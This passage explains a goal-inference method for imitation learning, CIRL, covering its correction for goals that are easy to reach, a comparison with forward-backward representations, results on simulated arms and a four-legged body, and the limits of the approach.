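The fourth step resembles the recognizer in InfoGAIL, which also learns from the student's own behavior. But an InfoGAIL code acquires meaning only during training, whereas a CIRL goal is a state of the environment from the start. The agent can also produce as many labeled examples as it needs, so no person has to label or group anything.

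At test time, the inference network receives one demonstration and combines the evidence from its steps. The policy then pursues the most likely goal without further training. In an example with a simulated four-legged agent, the estimate narrowed toward the true goal as the network received more of the demonstration, so the method can also work from an incomplete demonstration. In the hall, an agent that had practiced walking to many points along the curtain could recognize a walk to the ninth door without having watched anyone else walk.

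### Time spent is not the same as a goal

Wantlin and colleagues point out that people don't always spend most of their time on what they want. Their example is someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. To allow for this, the method has to consider how easy each goal is to reach. For a trajectory τ and a reward r_g for reaching g,

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g).

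The sum is the reward the demonstrator collected if g was the goal. Z_g adds up exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment makes them, so it is large when the reward for g is easy to obtain. Subtracting its logarithm prevents easy goals from looking likely just because almost any behavior would satisfy them. The inference network learns the effect of Z_g from examples of the agent pursuing different goals, without calculating Z_g itself.

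The paper compares this with forward-backward representations, an earlier method that infers rewards from the states a demonstrator visits. Suppose a person in room 1 can either stay there or try a door that opens half of the time, and nobody can return from room 2. A person who always tries the door evidently wants to reach room 2. But if each later step counts half as much as the one before, room 1 accounts for

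(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.25) = 2/3

of the person's time. The earlier method would give room 1 the higher reward and imitate the person by staying there. In their 2026 conference poster, Wantlin and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as assuming that matching the demonstrator's distribution is enough to infer the policy.

The example depends on heavy discounting. With a more typical discount factor of 0.99, room 1 accounts for only 2% of the time, and the earlier method gets the right answer. The error returns if the door opens less often than about once in a hundred tries, so the error matters most for goals that take a long time to reach.

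Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method infers the correct distribution over goals. The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the same kind of slightly random but otherwise optimal policy that the agent learns, and that training has found this policy. The method could still infer the wrong goal for a person with strong habits, such as the walkers in *GRAIL* who always went north first. It also assumes that goals are states, so a preference for turning left cannot count as a goal.

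### What practice achieved

The main tests, all in simulation, used a two-jointed arm that reached for targets, a larger arm that pushed an object, and a four-legged body that walked to different positions. The demonstrators were policies trained with access to the test distribution of goals, and the researchers sampled 2,000 goals from that distribution. Each student's score was its reward divided by the demonstrator's.

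CIRL scored higher than forward-backward representations in all three environments. It also beat a simple student that found the most similar state in the demonstration and copied the action taken there. That student did reasonably well with the two-jointed arm but scored below 20% in the more complex environments. The comparison with forward-backward representations is less conclusive, because that method usually learns from an existing dataset but had none here. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration might have improved its results.

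Taking the last state of the demonstration as the goal was also a strong baseline on these tasks, as expected if outcomes reveal goals. This baseline would fail for a jump, because the body has landed by the end. To test such cases, the researchers trained demonstrators to run forward at a minimum speed or jump to a target height, using ordinary rewards instead of goal states. They expanded CIRL's goals to include height and velocity, and CIRL again came closer to the demonstrators' performance than forward-backward representations did.

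Another comparison separated errors in inferring the goal from errors in reaching it. When the researchers gave the pushing arm the true goal, it imitated the demonstrator perfectly, so its errors without it came from inference. The four-legged body still imitated imperfectly when given the goal. Wantlin and colleagues think this was mainly because the goals it had practiced differed from those in the test.

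At most, the test goals were new outcomes in a known environment, since the agent had already explored that environment and may have practiced reaching nearly the same states. The main demonstrators had also learned by a method similar to the agent's, which probably made their behavior easier to interpret than a person's.

CIRL offers an alternative explanation for success on unseen goals. If a student learns from mixed demonstrations and also practices by itself, it may have learned to infer new goals entirely from practice. The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained on block arrangements did practice by itself. The student that Duan and colleagues trained by behavioral cloning did not, so its success is better evidence that demonstrations can teach goal inference, although it needed demonstrations paired by task.

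Unlike learning from recordings, practice also requires the learner to try out movements itself. The four-legged body practiced for 30 million steps to learn to reach positions, and for 600 million when its goals included height and velocity. That much practice is feasible in a fast simulator, but a surgical robot can't learn what its demonstrators want by trying out millions of movements on living tissue.
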